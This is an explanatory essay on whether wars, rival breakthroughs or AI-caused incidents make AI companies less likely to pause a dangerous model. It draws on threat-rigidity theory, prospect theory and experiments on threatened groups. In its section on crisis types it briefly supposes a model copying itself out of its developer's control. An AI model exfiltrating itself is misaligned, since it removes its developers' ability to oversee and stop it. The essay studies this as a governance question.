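# How acute crises affect the decision to pause a risky AI system

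## What a pause is and how a crisis could prevent one

Companies that build the most capable AI systems test them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Several have said in advance what they will do if a test finds such an ability, and one option is to pause, which means halting a model's training or keeping a finished model off the market. Twelve companies published safety frameworks like this after an international summit on AI in Seoul in 2024. But the test result could come in the middle of a war, or in the week that a competitor announces a large advance, when the people who promised to pause have strong reasons to keep going. Whether such a crisis makes a pause less likely is an empirical question without an obvious answer, since a bad enough scare might also make people more cautious.

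A *pause* is a temporary stop to the training, internal use or release of an AI system for safety reasons. It can last weeks or years. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, distinguish a short-term pause of months to years from a moratorium that might last for decades. A pause also differs from a general slowdown, although the distinction is blurry in practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and argues for a slower pace instead, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He also discloses that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026)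 calls this a pause, which is the right word for a stop to one system's training.

A *pause commitment* is an advance promise or rule to pause under specific conditions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes an ideal form with two paired thresholds. If a model reaches a certain level of danger, its safeguards must reach a matching level, and if they cannot, the developer pauses. The twelve frameworks the paper evaluates use much looser language. Most companies say they "may consider" a step like pausing, or will take it "as appropriate".

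A *warning* is new evidence that a particular AI system is dangerous. The evidence can fall short of proof, so a test that fails to rule out a dangerous ability also counts. An *override* is a decision to continue even though the conditions for a pause are met. If a company's policy says only that it "may consider" pausing, keeping the model running is not strictly an override, because the policy doesn't require a pause.

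An *acute crisis* is a situation that threatens vital interests, leaves little time to decide and comes largely as a surprise. *Crisis Management* (Shapiro and Gilbert, 1975), a review of over a hundred studies for the US Office of Naval Research, gives a similar definition that also includes uncertainty. The ordinary race between AI companies is intense, but it is not an acute crisis because everybody expects it.

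### What can stop, and who can order it

A developer can stop one part of its work on a model and continue the rest. Anthropic's training delay leaves its current models on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). A developer can also stop internal use separately from training and sale. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model (one of the most capable in existence) for research on making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the promise and finds it almost worthless. Even a real pause can be far too short. People usually think of pausing release, which can mean two rather different things: holding back a finished model or withdrawing one that people already depend on.

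The narrowest measure cuts off a single customer. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how institutions halt dangerous systems, does not count such measures as stopping rules because the system keeps running for everyone else. In practice, though, a restriction on some users can end access for all of them. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, and the company withdrew both from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality.

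Authority is just as divided. Staff can object or refuse to work, but they seldom have the formal power to stop anything. The 1,171 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) had no tools for slowing development themselves, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build them. Executives usually make the decision. A board of directors could overrule them, but Stelling and colleagues report that the frameworks do not make clear who makes the final decision or who can veto it.

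Governments have limited power to force a pause. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company frameworks and found that seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything. Only one binding provision covers the general-purpose models that individual products are built on. It lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. No AI-specific law in the United States lets an official halt a running system, and the June 2026 order rested on export controls. A crisis may also change who decides. The threat-rigidity thesis holds that threatened organizations take in less information, centralize control and fall back on familiar responses, which implies that the decision would move to more senior people.

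### The claim is a comparison

The hypothesis is that, given the same warning, a pause is less likely during an acute crisis than outside one. In symbols:

P(pause | warning, crisis) < P(pause | same warning, no crisis)

The hypothesis concerns responses to the same warning, so testing it requires comparing the share of warnings that lead to a pause rather than the number of pauses. Suppose that ten warnings arrive in calm years and five lead to a pause, while forty arrive in crisis years and ten lead to a pause. The hypothesis would be true, because each warning had a 50% chance of leading to a pause in calm years and only a 25% chance in a crisis. Someone who counted only the pauses might conclude that crises encourage restraint, since the crisis years contain twice as many.

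The opposite mistake is to assume that a system kept running during a war because of the war. Systems mostly keep running even without a crisis. Perez had two language models code reports of AI harm from a public database and found no stop in roughly 80% of 1,213 incidents. This figure isn't a base rate for frontier models, because most of the incidents involve things like deepfakes and misinformation, and dangers that were quietly averted are less likely to enter the database. Still, if continuing is common in ordinary times, one more case of it during a crisis is weak evidence that the crisis prevented a pause. Competition also exists in ordinary times, so it belongs on both sides of the comparison. *Pacing the Frontier* describes "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down unilaterally under normal conditions.

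Crises also differ in what they do to the decision, and three kinds need separate treatment.

An *outside emergency* is a war, pandemic or cyberattack in which the AI system is useful. The model that the warning is about may also be part of the response. Withdrawing it from hospitals or network defenders could do immediate harm, while delaying the training of its successor might not harm them for months. The harm from a pause therefore depends heavily on which activity stops.

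A *rival's sudden advance* has nearly the reverse effect. It doesn't create a new need for the existing model, but it means a company loses more by delaying training. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival has a new model, a six-week delay could make a company lose its lead rather than just part of it.

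An *incident caused by the system itself* is different because the crisis is also a warning. If a model copies itself out of its developer's control, the event is evidence about that model. The same warning has no calm version, so the comparison would have to be with something like a laboratory test that revealed the same behaviour. The opposing view is also most plausible for this kind of crisis. Barnett and Scher suggest that such an emergency could act as a *warning shot*, an incident serious enough to alarm decision-makers but not catastrophic, and could "spur serious efforts to Halt" if humanity survives it.

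### When stopping is worth the cost

A simple rule helps to separate a good reason for continuing from a bad one. Let *p* be the probability that the system causes a certain harm if it continues, *L* the loss if that happens, and *C* the cost of stopping. Assume for now that a pause removes the risk entirely. Then pause when

p × L > C

or, equivalently, when *p* is greater than C/L. The rule comes from weather forecasting, where the question is whether to pay for protection against a storm that may not arrive. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, credits it to work by Thompson in 1952 and Murphy in 1977.

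If p = 2%, L = 1,000 and C = 10, with L and C in the same unit, the expected loss from continuing is 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. That exceeds the 10 lost by pausing, so pausing is better. The break-even probability is 10/1,000, or 1%.

Most of these pauses would look unnecessary afterwards, because about 98 out of a hundred such warnings would have come to nothing. Pausing every time would lose 1,000 in total and never pausing would lose about 2,000 on average, so pausing every time is better at these numbers. The false alarms are still a real loss, and people who have sat through several may be less willing to pause again.

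The assumption that a pause removes the whole risk is generous, because a rival may build the same thing or the developer may resume with nothing fixed. Perez also points out that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, runs across several machines and services, so stopping it at one site can leave work going at another. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) gives the break-even probability when action only reduces the loss as C/(L + C − M), where *M* is the total loss, including the cost of acting, if the harm happens anyway. If a pause would only halve the damage, *M* is 500 + 10 = 510, and the break-even probability rises from 1% to 10/500, or 2%. Pausing and continuing are then equally good in the example, even without a crisis.

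### Three routes to an override

Now let a crisis begin while the warning stays the same. The system could keep running for at least three reasons.

| Situation | p, as decision-makers see it | L | C | p × L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 2% | 1,000 | 10 | 20 | Pause |
| Cost route | 2% | 1,000 | 50 | 20 | Continue |
| Perception route | 0.5% | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | Continue |
| Neglect route | Nobody asks | 1,000 | 10 | Nobody calculates | Continue |

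On the *cost route*, the crisis raises C from 10 to 50, perhaps because hospitals or network defenders now rely on the model. The break-even probability rises from 1% to 5%, so a 2% risk no longer justifies stopping. This can happen even if everyone reads the evidence correctly. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), on combining probability forecasts, includes a small example with the same structure, in which an AI answer with a 30% chance of being faulty is worth reviewing if the review costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not if it costs 40%.

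Continuing may then be justified, even though it overrides a commitment whose conditions refer only to danger. But decision-makers can exaggerate C as easily as they can underestimate p, and they may have estimated C for a total shutdown when a narrower pause would have been enough. The crisis can also raise L, if a failure would do more damage in wartime than in peacetime. If L also grows fivefold, to 5,000, the expected loss rises to 100 while C is 50, and the comparison again favors pausing by two to one.

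On the *perception route*, the loss from stopping is still 10, but the people in charge come to believe that the risk is 0.5%. They continue because this puts their estimate of the expected loss from continuing at only 5. That is sensible if a better test has shown that the first one was wrong, but it is an error if the warning has not changed, because the true expected loss is still 20. Shapiro and Gilbert describe one way this error can happen: a crisis brings so much information that some of it gets "selected out", and new information is not connected to earlier decisions. A test report from last month could be lost this way.

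On the *neglect route*, nobody estimates anything, because nobody raises the possibility of pausing. People at the meeting discuss how to use the model, and nobody asks whether to use it. One of Shapiro and Gilbert's better-supported findings is that people who feel more time pressure consider fewer alternatives. Their bar for "supported" was fairly low. It required two or more sound studies, plus either evidence from real decisions or a judgment that the result seemed to apply to real decisions. They also note that subjects in most psychological experiments already know all the options. Such experiments can show how stress changes a choice between bets, but they cannot show people failing to notice an option.

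An outsider who learns only that the system kept running cannot tell which of these happened. If the decision-makers followed the rule, the outsider can infer only that their estimate of p was no higher than their estimate of C/L. That is one inequality with three unknowns, and both a 2% risk with a cost of 50 and a 0.5% risk with a cost of 10 satisfy it. If they never made the comparison, the outsider learns nothing about their estimates.

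An outsider cannot easily fill in the numbers either. *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020) describes the costs of acting and of the bad outcome as often "multidimensional and unobservable", and proposes working out the range of cost ratios for which acting would be worthwhile. At p = 2%, a pause is worthwhile if the cost of stopping is less than a fiftieth of the cost of the harm. Working out this range makes the disagreement more precise, but it does not show which ratio the decision-makers had in mind, or whether they had one.

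The outcome is little help either. If the true risk is 2%, a mistaken override ends without disaster 98 times in 100, and everyone involved can then say that the danger was small or the need was great. Records from the time are better evidence. If the risk estimate fell from 2% before the crisis to 0.5% during it, with no new test in between, that would suggest the perception route. Minutes that never mention stopping would suggest neglect, although people also leave out what they think is too obvious to write down.

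## What theories of organizations under threat predict

On the perception and neglect routes, capable people misjudge a warning or never discuss it, when a mistake could do serious harm. The best-known explanation is the threat-rigidity thesis, which Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton published in 1981. They based the thesis on existing research. According to Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary of their paper, they reviewed mid-century experiments on stress in individuals, research on cohesion and conformity in groups, and studies of organizations in crisis or retrenchment.

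### From threat to familiar response

The model starts with a perceived threat. *Changes in the work environment for creativity* (Amabile and Conti, 1999), which applies the theory to a company that was cutting jobs, defines a threat as an outside event or circumstance in which people expect harm to their vital interests. A danger counts only if people perceive it, and it doesn't have to be real. A company that wrongly believes a rival has overtaken it is therefore under threat.

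Under threat, people in an organization take in less information, because they attend to fewer things and use fewer channels. Control also passes to fewer people, usually higher up. Both changes push the organization toward its dominant response, the course of action it has practised most. Its leaders lack information that might show the old response doesn't fit, and the people who would suggest something else have lost influence.

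Staw, Sandelands and Dutton described this pattern in individuals, groups and organizations, according to *Threat rigidity hypothesis* (2008), a reader's notes on their paper. A threatened individual relies on prior expectations, focuses on the most prominent cues and may fail to heed warnings or follow directions. Members of a threatened group turn toward each other and away from other groups. They seek consensus, ignore unusual solutions and play down dissent. In a threatened organization, messages overload the usual channels, so people simplify what they pass on and rely on what they already know. Authority moves to higher levels, procedures become more formal, and managers cut costs.

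Hermann (1963), in *Some Consequences of Crisis Which Limit the Viability of Organizations*, proposed that a crisis reduces the number of communication channels in use and overloads those that remain. A leader can therefore receive more messages from fewer people. In one of Hermann's examples, from August 1914, General Joffre and his staff at the French high command held to their planned offensive and neglected field commanders who were trying to warn them of a possible German encirclement. Hermann offered such cases as illustrations and said that conclusive evidence would need more systematic research.

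### When a threat unites people and when it divides them

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton predicted that a group would unite, support its existing leaders and centralize control if it blamed the threat on an outside source and expected to prevail. If the group blamed its own failings or expected to lose, they predicted that cohesion would fall, leaders would become less secure, dissent would appear and control would loosen. Psych Safety describes this second half of the model as "usually forgotten".

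They also did not think rigidity was always a mistake. They called the effect two-edged, because it can raise either an organization's chance of survival or its chance of extinction. When circumstances change gradually, an old solution may still be right, and a group that returns to it saves time. A hospital facing a bad but ordinary flu season is probably better off following its usual plan than inventing a new one. When circumstances change radically, earlier learning no longer applies, and rigidity makes the danger worse. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003) note that "threat-rigidity" became a pejorative term, which its inventors had not intended.

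In *Old Habits Die Hard*, the largest recent review of this literature, DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025, *Journal of Management*) find that researchers have not kept to the theory's assumptions and core arguments, and have done little to develop it despite its four decades of popularity. They ask researchers to establish which threats produce rigid responses and when the theory holds, and to use better methods for tracking its effects across levels and over time.

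The 1981 paper treats individuals, groups and organizations as parallel, but it acknowledges that the studies it combined used overlapping rather than equivalent ideas of threat and control. The evidence on individuals came largely from the 1940s and 1950s. Laboratory evidence that frightened people notice less doesn't show that a company under threat will centralize, and decades of citations don't supply the missing evidence. This matters for anyone who cites the theory in an argument about AI. The evidence on individuals is also now mixed. Laycock's doctoral thesis found that threatened people were less likely to persevere with a choice.

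### An AI developer under threat

Applying the model to an AI developer requires an inference at every step. Suppose a company's testers report that an AI model may be able to plan attacks on computer networks. Two days later a war begins, and the country's network defenders already use that AI model.

Decision-makers focus on the war and pay less attention to the test report. This inference is fairly plausible, since the war is visible and the report concerns something that may never happen. It is much weaker when the system itself caused the crisis. If the model has just broken into somebody's network, the emergency and the warning both draw attention to the model.

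Next, the report loses detail as it moves up the organization. The testers may have written that they could not rule out a dangerous ability and had tried only some of the methods an attacker might use. By the time this reaches an emergency meeting, it may have become "no clear evidence of danger", even if nobody lied. This inference rests on the prediction that threatened organizations simplify their communication, and it provides a mechanism for the perception route.

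Control then passes to people who know the system second-hand. Weick, quoted in *Crisis Decision Making* ('t Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin, 1993), pointed out that the person with authority may not be the one best able to handle the problem. But executives usually decide whether to pause a system even in calm times, so a crisis might change only whom they consult. Hermann cites a study of the US State Department in which officials consulted fewer people about a problem when time pressure increased.

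Finally, objections start to look like delay. If a tester asks whether the company should withdraw the AI model, colleagues who are trying to help network defenders may see this safety question as an obstacle. Adomeit, a scholar of international crises whom 't Hart and colleagues also quote, wrote that "Criticism, dissent and mutual recrimination, literally, must wait until the crisis is over". According to the theory, this should happen only while the company blames an outsider for the crisis and expects to cope.

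Hermann suggests that leaders under stress may change the standard by which they judge performance, a possibility the 1981 model does not include. One large library, for example, relaxed its time limits for fetching books. A developer could similarly raise the level of danger at which its policy requires a pause. The company would then be complying with its policy, and someone reading the records later might find no override.

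### Whether control really moves to the top

Researchers who study government crises call the control step the *centralization thesis*. 't Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin found that the term covered three patterns: a few leaders and their closest advisers make the decisions, central government takes over from local government, or the executive gains emergency powers at the expense of parliament and the courts. The nearest equivalents for AI would be a handful of executives deciding without their usual advisers, a government taking the decision away from the company, and a government setting aside ordinary legal procedure.

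The international crises that scholars studied first, which mostly involved presidents, monarchs and their advisers, support the thesis well. 't Hart and colleagues looked at a wider range of emergencies, including riots, accidents and a spaceflight, and described seven other patterns. Sometimes authority moved downward, either by plan or by improvisation. Sometimes agencies fought over it, or leaders insisted the problem belonged to someone else. In other cases officials made no decision, froze, or left the people on the spot to act by themselves.

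Their account of Apollo 13, which draws on work by Charles Perrow, describes a situation similar to a decision about a pause. After an explosion on the spacecraft in 1970, the flight managers on the ground wanted to continue toward a Moon landing. The astronauts, who had felt the explosion, were more aware of the damage. Ground control gradually gave up some authority, and the two groups brought the spacecraft home together. The people with the better evidence gained influence during the crisis, which is the opposite of what the threat-rigidity model predicts.

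In the Heysel Stadium disaster of 1985, by contrast, British football supporters attacked Italian supporters in Brussels before a European final, and the panic killed 39 people. For a critical 25 minutes, several police officers in that part of the stadium could see how serious the situation was becoming. Their instructions were vague, they couldn't reach their commander, and the chain of command did not let them contact anyone higher. Because authority was centralized, the officers who saw the danger had no power to act on it. Later that evening, officials in the stadium's VIP lounge let the match go ahead to give police reinforcements time to arrive. They never considered ending the television broadcast, which is a small, well-documented case of the neglect route.

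't Hart and colleagues chose these cases to show that the alternatives exist, so the cases cannot show how common each alternative is. *Models of crisis decision making and the 1990-91 Gulf War* supports the older view, finding that presidents are at their most powerful in crises and that rivalry between agencies diminishes. It also finds that this rivalry best explains how officials put together the options. If AI companies work in the same way, a pause could drop off the list of options before a chief executive sees it.

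The disagreement may arise partly because people have different decisions in mind. *Frontline Crisis Response* (2023) attributes the appeal of central command to the speed and coordination it allows, and reports critics' objection that leaders lack awareness of the situation. 't Hart and colleagues separate strategic choices from operational ones and propose, as hypotheses for others to test, that the outcome depends on time pressure and on how the organization worked beforehand. Under high time pressure, a strict hierarchy would centralize further while its staff froze. In an organization that runs on loosely connected projects, leaders would let authority pass to lower levels or disclaim responsibility, and the staff would improvise. Pausing an important model is a strategic choice, so in a hierarchical company the decision would probably go to the top. In a looser one, executives might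 say that the decision was the government's to make.

The effects of freezing and evasion also depend on whether the model has been released. If nobody decides anything, a model that customers already use keeps running, while an unreleased model stays unreleased because it needs approval. Paralysis therefore favors an override for a released model and a pause for an unreleased one, even though the executives may be equally confused in both cases.

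### Whether building is the dominant response

The model predicts that a threatened developer will do what it has practised most. Concluding that it will not pause requires assuming that its most practised response is to keep building, and this assumption is the weakest step in the argument.

The assumption is plausible because developers train, test, release and improve models all the time but rarely pause for safety. A written policy does not make pausing a practised response, especially if it states only that the company "may consider" pausing. A single pause in calm conditions would not change the habit much either.

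Engineers routinely stop things, for example by withdrawing a faulty software update or restarting a training run that has gone wrong. These stops are usually brief and inexpensive, and the people who order them are close to the fault. One company can therefore have several dominant responses. An engineer on call may be used to shutting down a system that misbehaves, and an executive to launching products and answering competitors. If this is right, centralization matters mainly because it changes whose habits shape the decision. Moving the decision from the engineer to the executive could change the likely outcome from a stop to an override, even if both have read the same report.

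The model also predicts that threatened organizations make their procedures more formal, which can favor pausing. A company whose procedure specifies exactly when to stop, and who must do it, might follow it more strictly in a crisis than in calm times. A procedure that asks executives to use their judgment gives them nothing definite to follow. The theory therefore predicts an override in one company and a pause in another, depending on what each had written down and rehearsed.

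Plotnick, Turoff and Van Den Eede (2009), in *Reexamining threat rigidity*, draw on earlier theory and results to argue that organizations can respond less rigidly to threats. They point to the principles of high-reliability organizations, which run dangerous operations with very few accidents, and to crew resource management, which trains aircrews to communicate and share work under pressure. Crew training is supposed to make people more flexible in an emergency, whereas rehearsing a stop leaves them rigid but changes which response they fall back on. A rigid pause can also be a mistake, for example if hospitals depend on the system and the warning is a false alarm.

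### Rival accounts

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory (1979) seems at first to contradict threat-rigidity. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, often the present situation, and each additional unit of loss hurts less than the one before. They may therefore gamble to avoid a certain loss even when the gamble is worse on average.

In the running example, this could prevent a pause. Pausing brings a certain loss of 10, while continuing brings a 2% chance of losing 1,000. Suppose that the pain of a loss grows with its square root, which exaggerates the effect but keeps the arithmetic simple. The pain of pausing is then √10, or about 3.2, and the expected pain of continuing is 0.02 × √1,000, or about 0.6. The break-even probability rises from 1% to √(10/1,000), or 10%. A decision-maker who feels losses in this way would continue even after judging the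 odds and the losses correctly.

In their work on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky also found that people give small probabilities too much weight, which helps to explain why they buy insurance. A company could likewise give too much weight to a 2% chance of disaster, which would make a pause more likely. The popular summary of the theory, that people facing losses take more risk, is therefore a poor guide to rare disasters, but it fits a rival's advance better. A company that has just lost its lead can pause and make the loss certain, or continue and have perhaps an even chance of catching up.

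Threat-rigidity theory predicts that an organization under threat will be cautious and stick to familiar behavior, while prospect theory predicts that it will gamble. For an AI developer, continuing to build can fit both predictions, because it is what the company knows best and may also be the dangerous choice. Overriding a pause is therefore consistent with either theory. A better test would be whether the company tries something both new and risky, such as giving an untested model control of the company's servers.

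Outside AI, *Going for it on fourth down* (2018) found that rivalry increased risk taking, whereas threat-rigidity suggests it would make people more conservative. *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities* separated the features of a threat that matter in threat-rigidity from those that matter in prospect theory, and found that threats had the effects earlier work predicted. George et al. (2006) combine the two theories to predict how decision-makers respond when their organization's legitimacy is in danger. The theories may therefore describe different parts of one decision. Fear of losing control could make people rigid, while fear of a certain loss could make them gamble.

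Other theories predict that threatened organizations will change. When an organization's results fall short of its goals, its managers search for other ways of working, which could lead them to consider a pause. Sarkar and Osiyevskyy (2018), in *Organizational change and rigidity during crisis*, conclude that three decades of research have not settled which response prevails, since there are arguments and results supporting both. Osiyevskyy, Sinha and Sarkar (2021), in *Thriving on adversity*, suggest reconciling the two views by recognizing that managers become rigid when they feel that they lack time or cannot predict what will happen. An acute crisis creates both conditions, so organizations should usually respond rigidly at first and search for alternatives later. A company might refuse to pause on the day of an incident but agree to it three weeks later. The search could also lead to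 something other than a pause, such as a faster way to train models.

Groupthink, the best-known theory of bad group decisions, describes a failure that can happen without a crisis. Irving Janis proposed in 1972 that members of a close-knit group can want agreement so much that they stop weighing the alternatives realistically. If closeness is the cause, a close-knit group of executives will ignore warnings in calm years too, and a crisis need not make a pause any less likely. Janis also listed stress from external threats among the conditions that encourage groupthink, along with isolation from outsiders, a biased leader and a recent failure. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton noticed that every case behind Janis's theory had involved an external threat, and suggested that the threat might start the process, rather than the closeness. They cited an experiment in which making a group more cohesive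 did not worsen its decisions, contrary to Janis's prediction. *Beyond fiasco*, a critical review of the research, also questions groupthink's assumptions.

Clark Gilbert's 2005 study of newspaper companies facing digital publishing distinguishes two kinds of rigidity. ESCP's *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary* defines *resource rigidity* as a failure to change what an organization invests in, and *routine rigidity* as a failure to change the processes that use those resources. Gilbert found that a strong sense of threat led companies to spend more freely but made their routines more rigid. This fits poorly with the 1981 model, which predicts that threatened organizations will conserve resources. In an AI company, the same pattern might mean much more money for safety research but no change in the release schedule. Outsiders could easily think the company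 had taken the warning seriously. ESCP describes Gilbert's work as influential but limited, and reports a later study that replicated and extended it.

The table applies these theories to the three kinds of crisis. Each entry is an inference, and "less likely" means less likely than after the same warning in calm conditions.

| Theory | Outside emergency | Rival's sudden advance | Incident caused by the system |
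|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-rigidity | Pause less likely if building is the dominant response and the company expects to cope | Pause less likely while the company expects to catch up; more dissent if it does not | More room for objectors if the company blames itself; less if it blames outsiders |
| Prospect theory | Depends on whether leaders focus on the cost of stopping or on the rare disaster | Pause less likely, because it makes the loss of the lead certain | Unclear: leaders may gamble to recover or pay to avoid a repeat |
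| Failure-induced search | Little effect, since the company's own methods have not failed | Search for better ways to compete, which may not include a pause | Pause more likely, probably after the first days |
| Groupthink | Pause less likely if leaders are close-knit and isolated | Pause less likely on the same condition | Pause less likely if leaders close ranks after the failure |
| Gilbert's two rigidities | More spending on the emergency, same release routine | More spending on competing, same release routine | More spending on safety, but no pause unless stopping is already a routine |

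The theories come closest to agreeing about a rival's advance, since none gives a clear reason to expect it to lead to more pauses. They differ most about an incident caused by the system itself. If a company blames itself for such an incident and its objectors gain influence, the outcome matches the neglected half of the 1981 model. If executives accept the blame but still shut the objectors out, groupthink would be the better explanation. Even if objectors gain influence, a pause may not follow, because looser control lets people argue for stopping but can also leave nobody with enough authority to order it.

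## What experiments on threatened groups found

Researchers can test parts of the threat-rigidity thesis by threatening some groups, chosen at random, and comparing their behavior with that of similar groups that weren't threatened. Any difference probably comes from the threat. The results give more support to the prediction that threatened groups take in less information than to the prediction that they centralize control. None of these experiments asked anyone to decide whether to stop a dangerous AI system, so they bear only indirectly on the decision to pause one.

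In an early test, Gladstein and Reilly (1985) had 24 groups play a management game. Threat restricted the information the groups used but did not concentrate influence in fewer people. Kamphuis (2010), in *Power to the Edge… Also under Threat?*, notes that games like this involve realistic teamwork but give the experimenter little control. Each group's choices change what it faces next, so after a few rounds the groups may no longer be solving the same problem.

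### Whether threatened leaders listen less

Driskell and Salas (1991), in *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, tested the prediction about control on 78 male students at a US Navy technical school. Each student believed he was working with a partner, who was actually a videotape recording. For some students the partner was "Lieutenant Webster", who outranked them, and for others he was "Seaman Webster", whom they outranked. The researchers also chose at random which students would work under threat. They told those students that tear gas would enter the room during the task, and that only the students' own final answers would count toward the team's score. Warning signs and exhaust vents made the story believable, but the researchers released no gas.

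The student looked at 25 slides, each with two checkerboard patterns, and said which pattern contained more white. The researchers had picked patterns that people chose about equally often, so the student had no good basis for an answer. He gave a first answer, saw his partner's answer and then gave a final one. On most slides the researchers made the partner disagree, and they counted how often the student kept his first answer.

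| Student's rank | Kept own answer, no threat | Kept own answer, threat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the partner | .570 | .411 | −.159 |
| Above the partner | .733 | .595 | −.138 |

Under threat, the lower-ranked and higher-ranked students both gave way more often, and by similar amounts. If threat centralized control, the lower-ranked students should have given way more often and the higher-ranked students less often. Threat made the higher-ranked students listen more, but rank mattered as much as before, since they still kept their own answer in about six disagreements out of ten.

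In a crisis, an executive may become more willing to listen to a warning, but the tester who brings it may also become more willing to drop it, and then the executive's willingness does not help. Driskell and Salas describe a 1971 flight-simulator study in which captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach. A quarter of the simulated flights crashed because the first officer did not take over.

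Earlier studies had mixed results. Hamblin found in 1958 that groups under stress accepted a leader's suggestions more readily, while Lanzetta found in 1955 that four-person groups under stress sought more opinions and competed less for leadership. Torrance's work on military teams fits the tear-gas result best, because members deferred more to their leaders and the leaders asked for more advice.

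Driskell and Salas suggest that people who feel threatened may want to check their judgment against someone else's, or may want to share the responsibility if things go wrong. When deciding whether to pause an AI system, an executive who wants to check their judgment might ask a tester how strong the evidence is, while one who wants to share responsibility might be satisfied once everyone in the room has agreed to continue.

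### Planning an evacuation while expecting to lose oxygen

Kamphuis objects that tasks like comparing two patterns involve no real teamwork. His own experiment required three-person teams to work together to plan the evacuation of a group of people from hostile territory. He recruited 81 civilians, enough for 27 teams, and reported comparisons between 13 threatened and 13 unthreatened teams. One member of each team handled intelligence, another handled logistics, and the third led the operation. Each had information the others lacked. Messages arrived throughout. In one, a patrol reported seeing 20 rebels, some with rocket launchers, beside a possible route. Others contained greetings from home or news of a demonstration.

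The threatened teams believed they were taking part in a study of teamwork at high altitude. They sat in a climate chamber where the oxygen would supposedly drop to levels found at up to 6,000 meters, though the air never changed. A physician warned them about headaches, vomiting and fainting.

| Difference in threatened teams | How Kamphuis measured it | d |
|---|---|---|
| Opened fewer messages with relevant but hidden information | Computer log | 0.72 |
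| Had a poorer overview of the situation | Questionnaire | 1.03 |
| Had more controlling leaders | Questionnaire | 1.17 |
| Had less participative leaders | Questionnaire | 0.76 |
| Deliberated less | Content of e-mails | 1.05 |
| Coordinated less | Computer log | 0.90 |
| Supported one another less | Computer log | 0.71 |
| Made more errors | Evacuation plan | 2.06 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much teams in the same condition vary. If the scores follow a bell curve, d = 0.72 means the average threatened team opened fewer of these messages than about 76% of the unthreatened teams. At d = 1.17, the average threatened leader was more controlling than about 88% of the unthreatened leaders. At d = 2.06, a very large effect for psychology, the average threatened team made more errors than about 98% of the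 unthreatened teams.

However, the sample was small, with thirteen teams in each condition. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect on errors is 1.1 to 3.0, so the effect is probably large, though its exact size is unclear. The interval for opened messages is about −0.1 to 1.5. The results for opened messages, participative leadership and mutual support are statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which tests only for a difference in the predicted direction.

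The result for messages is still the closest parallel to a neglected AI warning. Teams had to open messages to get the relevant facts, and threatened people opened fewer of them, even though nobody had hidden the facts or told them to ignore safety. But the threatened teams also talked less and had a poorer overview, and the experiment does not separate these effects, so the unopened messages may explain only some of the errors.

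Kamphuis then tested whether training could protect teams, in a second experiment with 174 officer cadets in 58 teams and the same kind of evacuation task. Some teams first received training that explained each member's role and led the team through a discussion of how to combine what they knew. The aim was to strengthen *transactive memory*, a team's shared knowledge of who knows what. Threat harmed transactive memory, coordination and the monitoring of one another's work in the untrained teams, but not in the trained ones. In *The Effects of Acute Stressors on Transactive Memory and Shared Mental Models*, Ellis (2003) also found that stress hampered the development of transactive memory in temporary project teams.

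The training addressed how members cooperate, which does not show that a trained leader would give up any control. Driskell and Salas cite an experiment by Katz in which researchers trained only the lower-status members to be more assertive. Those members spoke up somewhat more, but the higher-status members reacted with considerable hostility. Training testers to object may therefore achieve little unless executives are trained too.

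### Why the group results conflict

Leaders listened more in the tear-gas experiment and exerted more control in the evacuation experiment. Both results can be true because the experiments measured different things. Driskell and Salas counted how often a person accepted someone else's answer to a nearly 50-50 question, while Kamphuis asked team members how their leader had behaved over a whole planning session. A leader can accept a colleague's guess about a pattern and still keep close control of a planning session.

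The tasks also differed. The Navy students could do theirs alone, and a partner's answer was a second opinion that took no effort to get. In the evacuation task, nobody could make a good plan alone, and getting information from a colleague took time and effort. Threat may make people more receptive to advice that is already in front of them but less likely to look for it. A warning about an AI system might come from a chief scientist who walks into the emergency meeting, or it might be in an appendix to a test report, where it is easier to miss.

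The type of threat explains less of the difference between the two experiments than it first seems to. Driskell and Salas distinguish *ambient stress*, which continues however well people perform, from stress that good performance removes. Both experiments used ambient stress, since correct answers would not have stopped the tear gas and a good evacuation plan would not have prevented the loss of oxygen. In the 1981 model, groups centralize control only if they can overcome the threat. The teams could not do so in either experiment, yet control tightened in one of them.

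The source of a threat seems to matter for cooperation. In *Anticipatory Threat Mitigates the Breakdown of Group Cooperation*, 105 people in groups of three decided how much to contribute to a common fund. When they faced possible electric shocks, fewer of them left the contributions to others. This is some of the best laboratory evidence for the opposing view, because a pause by several AI companies also requires each of them to give something up for a shared benefit. But the shocks came from outside the group. Companies that fear one another's progress are more like the groups in *Perceived Threat, Cohesion, and Group Problem Solving in Intergroup Conflict* (Rempel and Fisher, 1997), where 31 groups of college men played out a conflict over values and scarce resources. Groups whose sense of threat rose sharply became worse at solving problems. The study did not randomly assign groups to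 feel more threatened, so poor problem solving may also have caused some of the fear.

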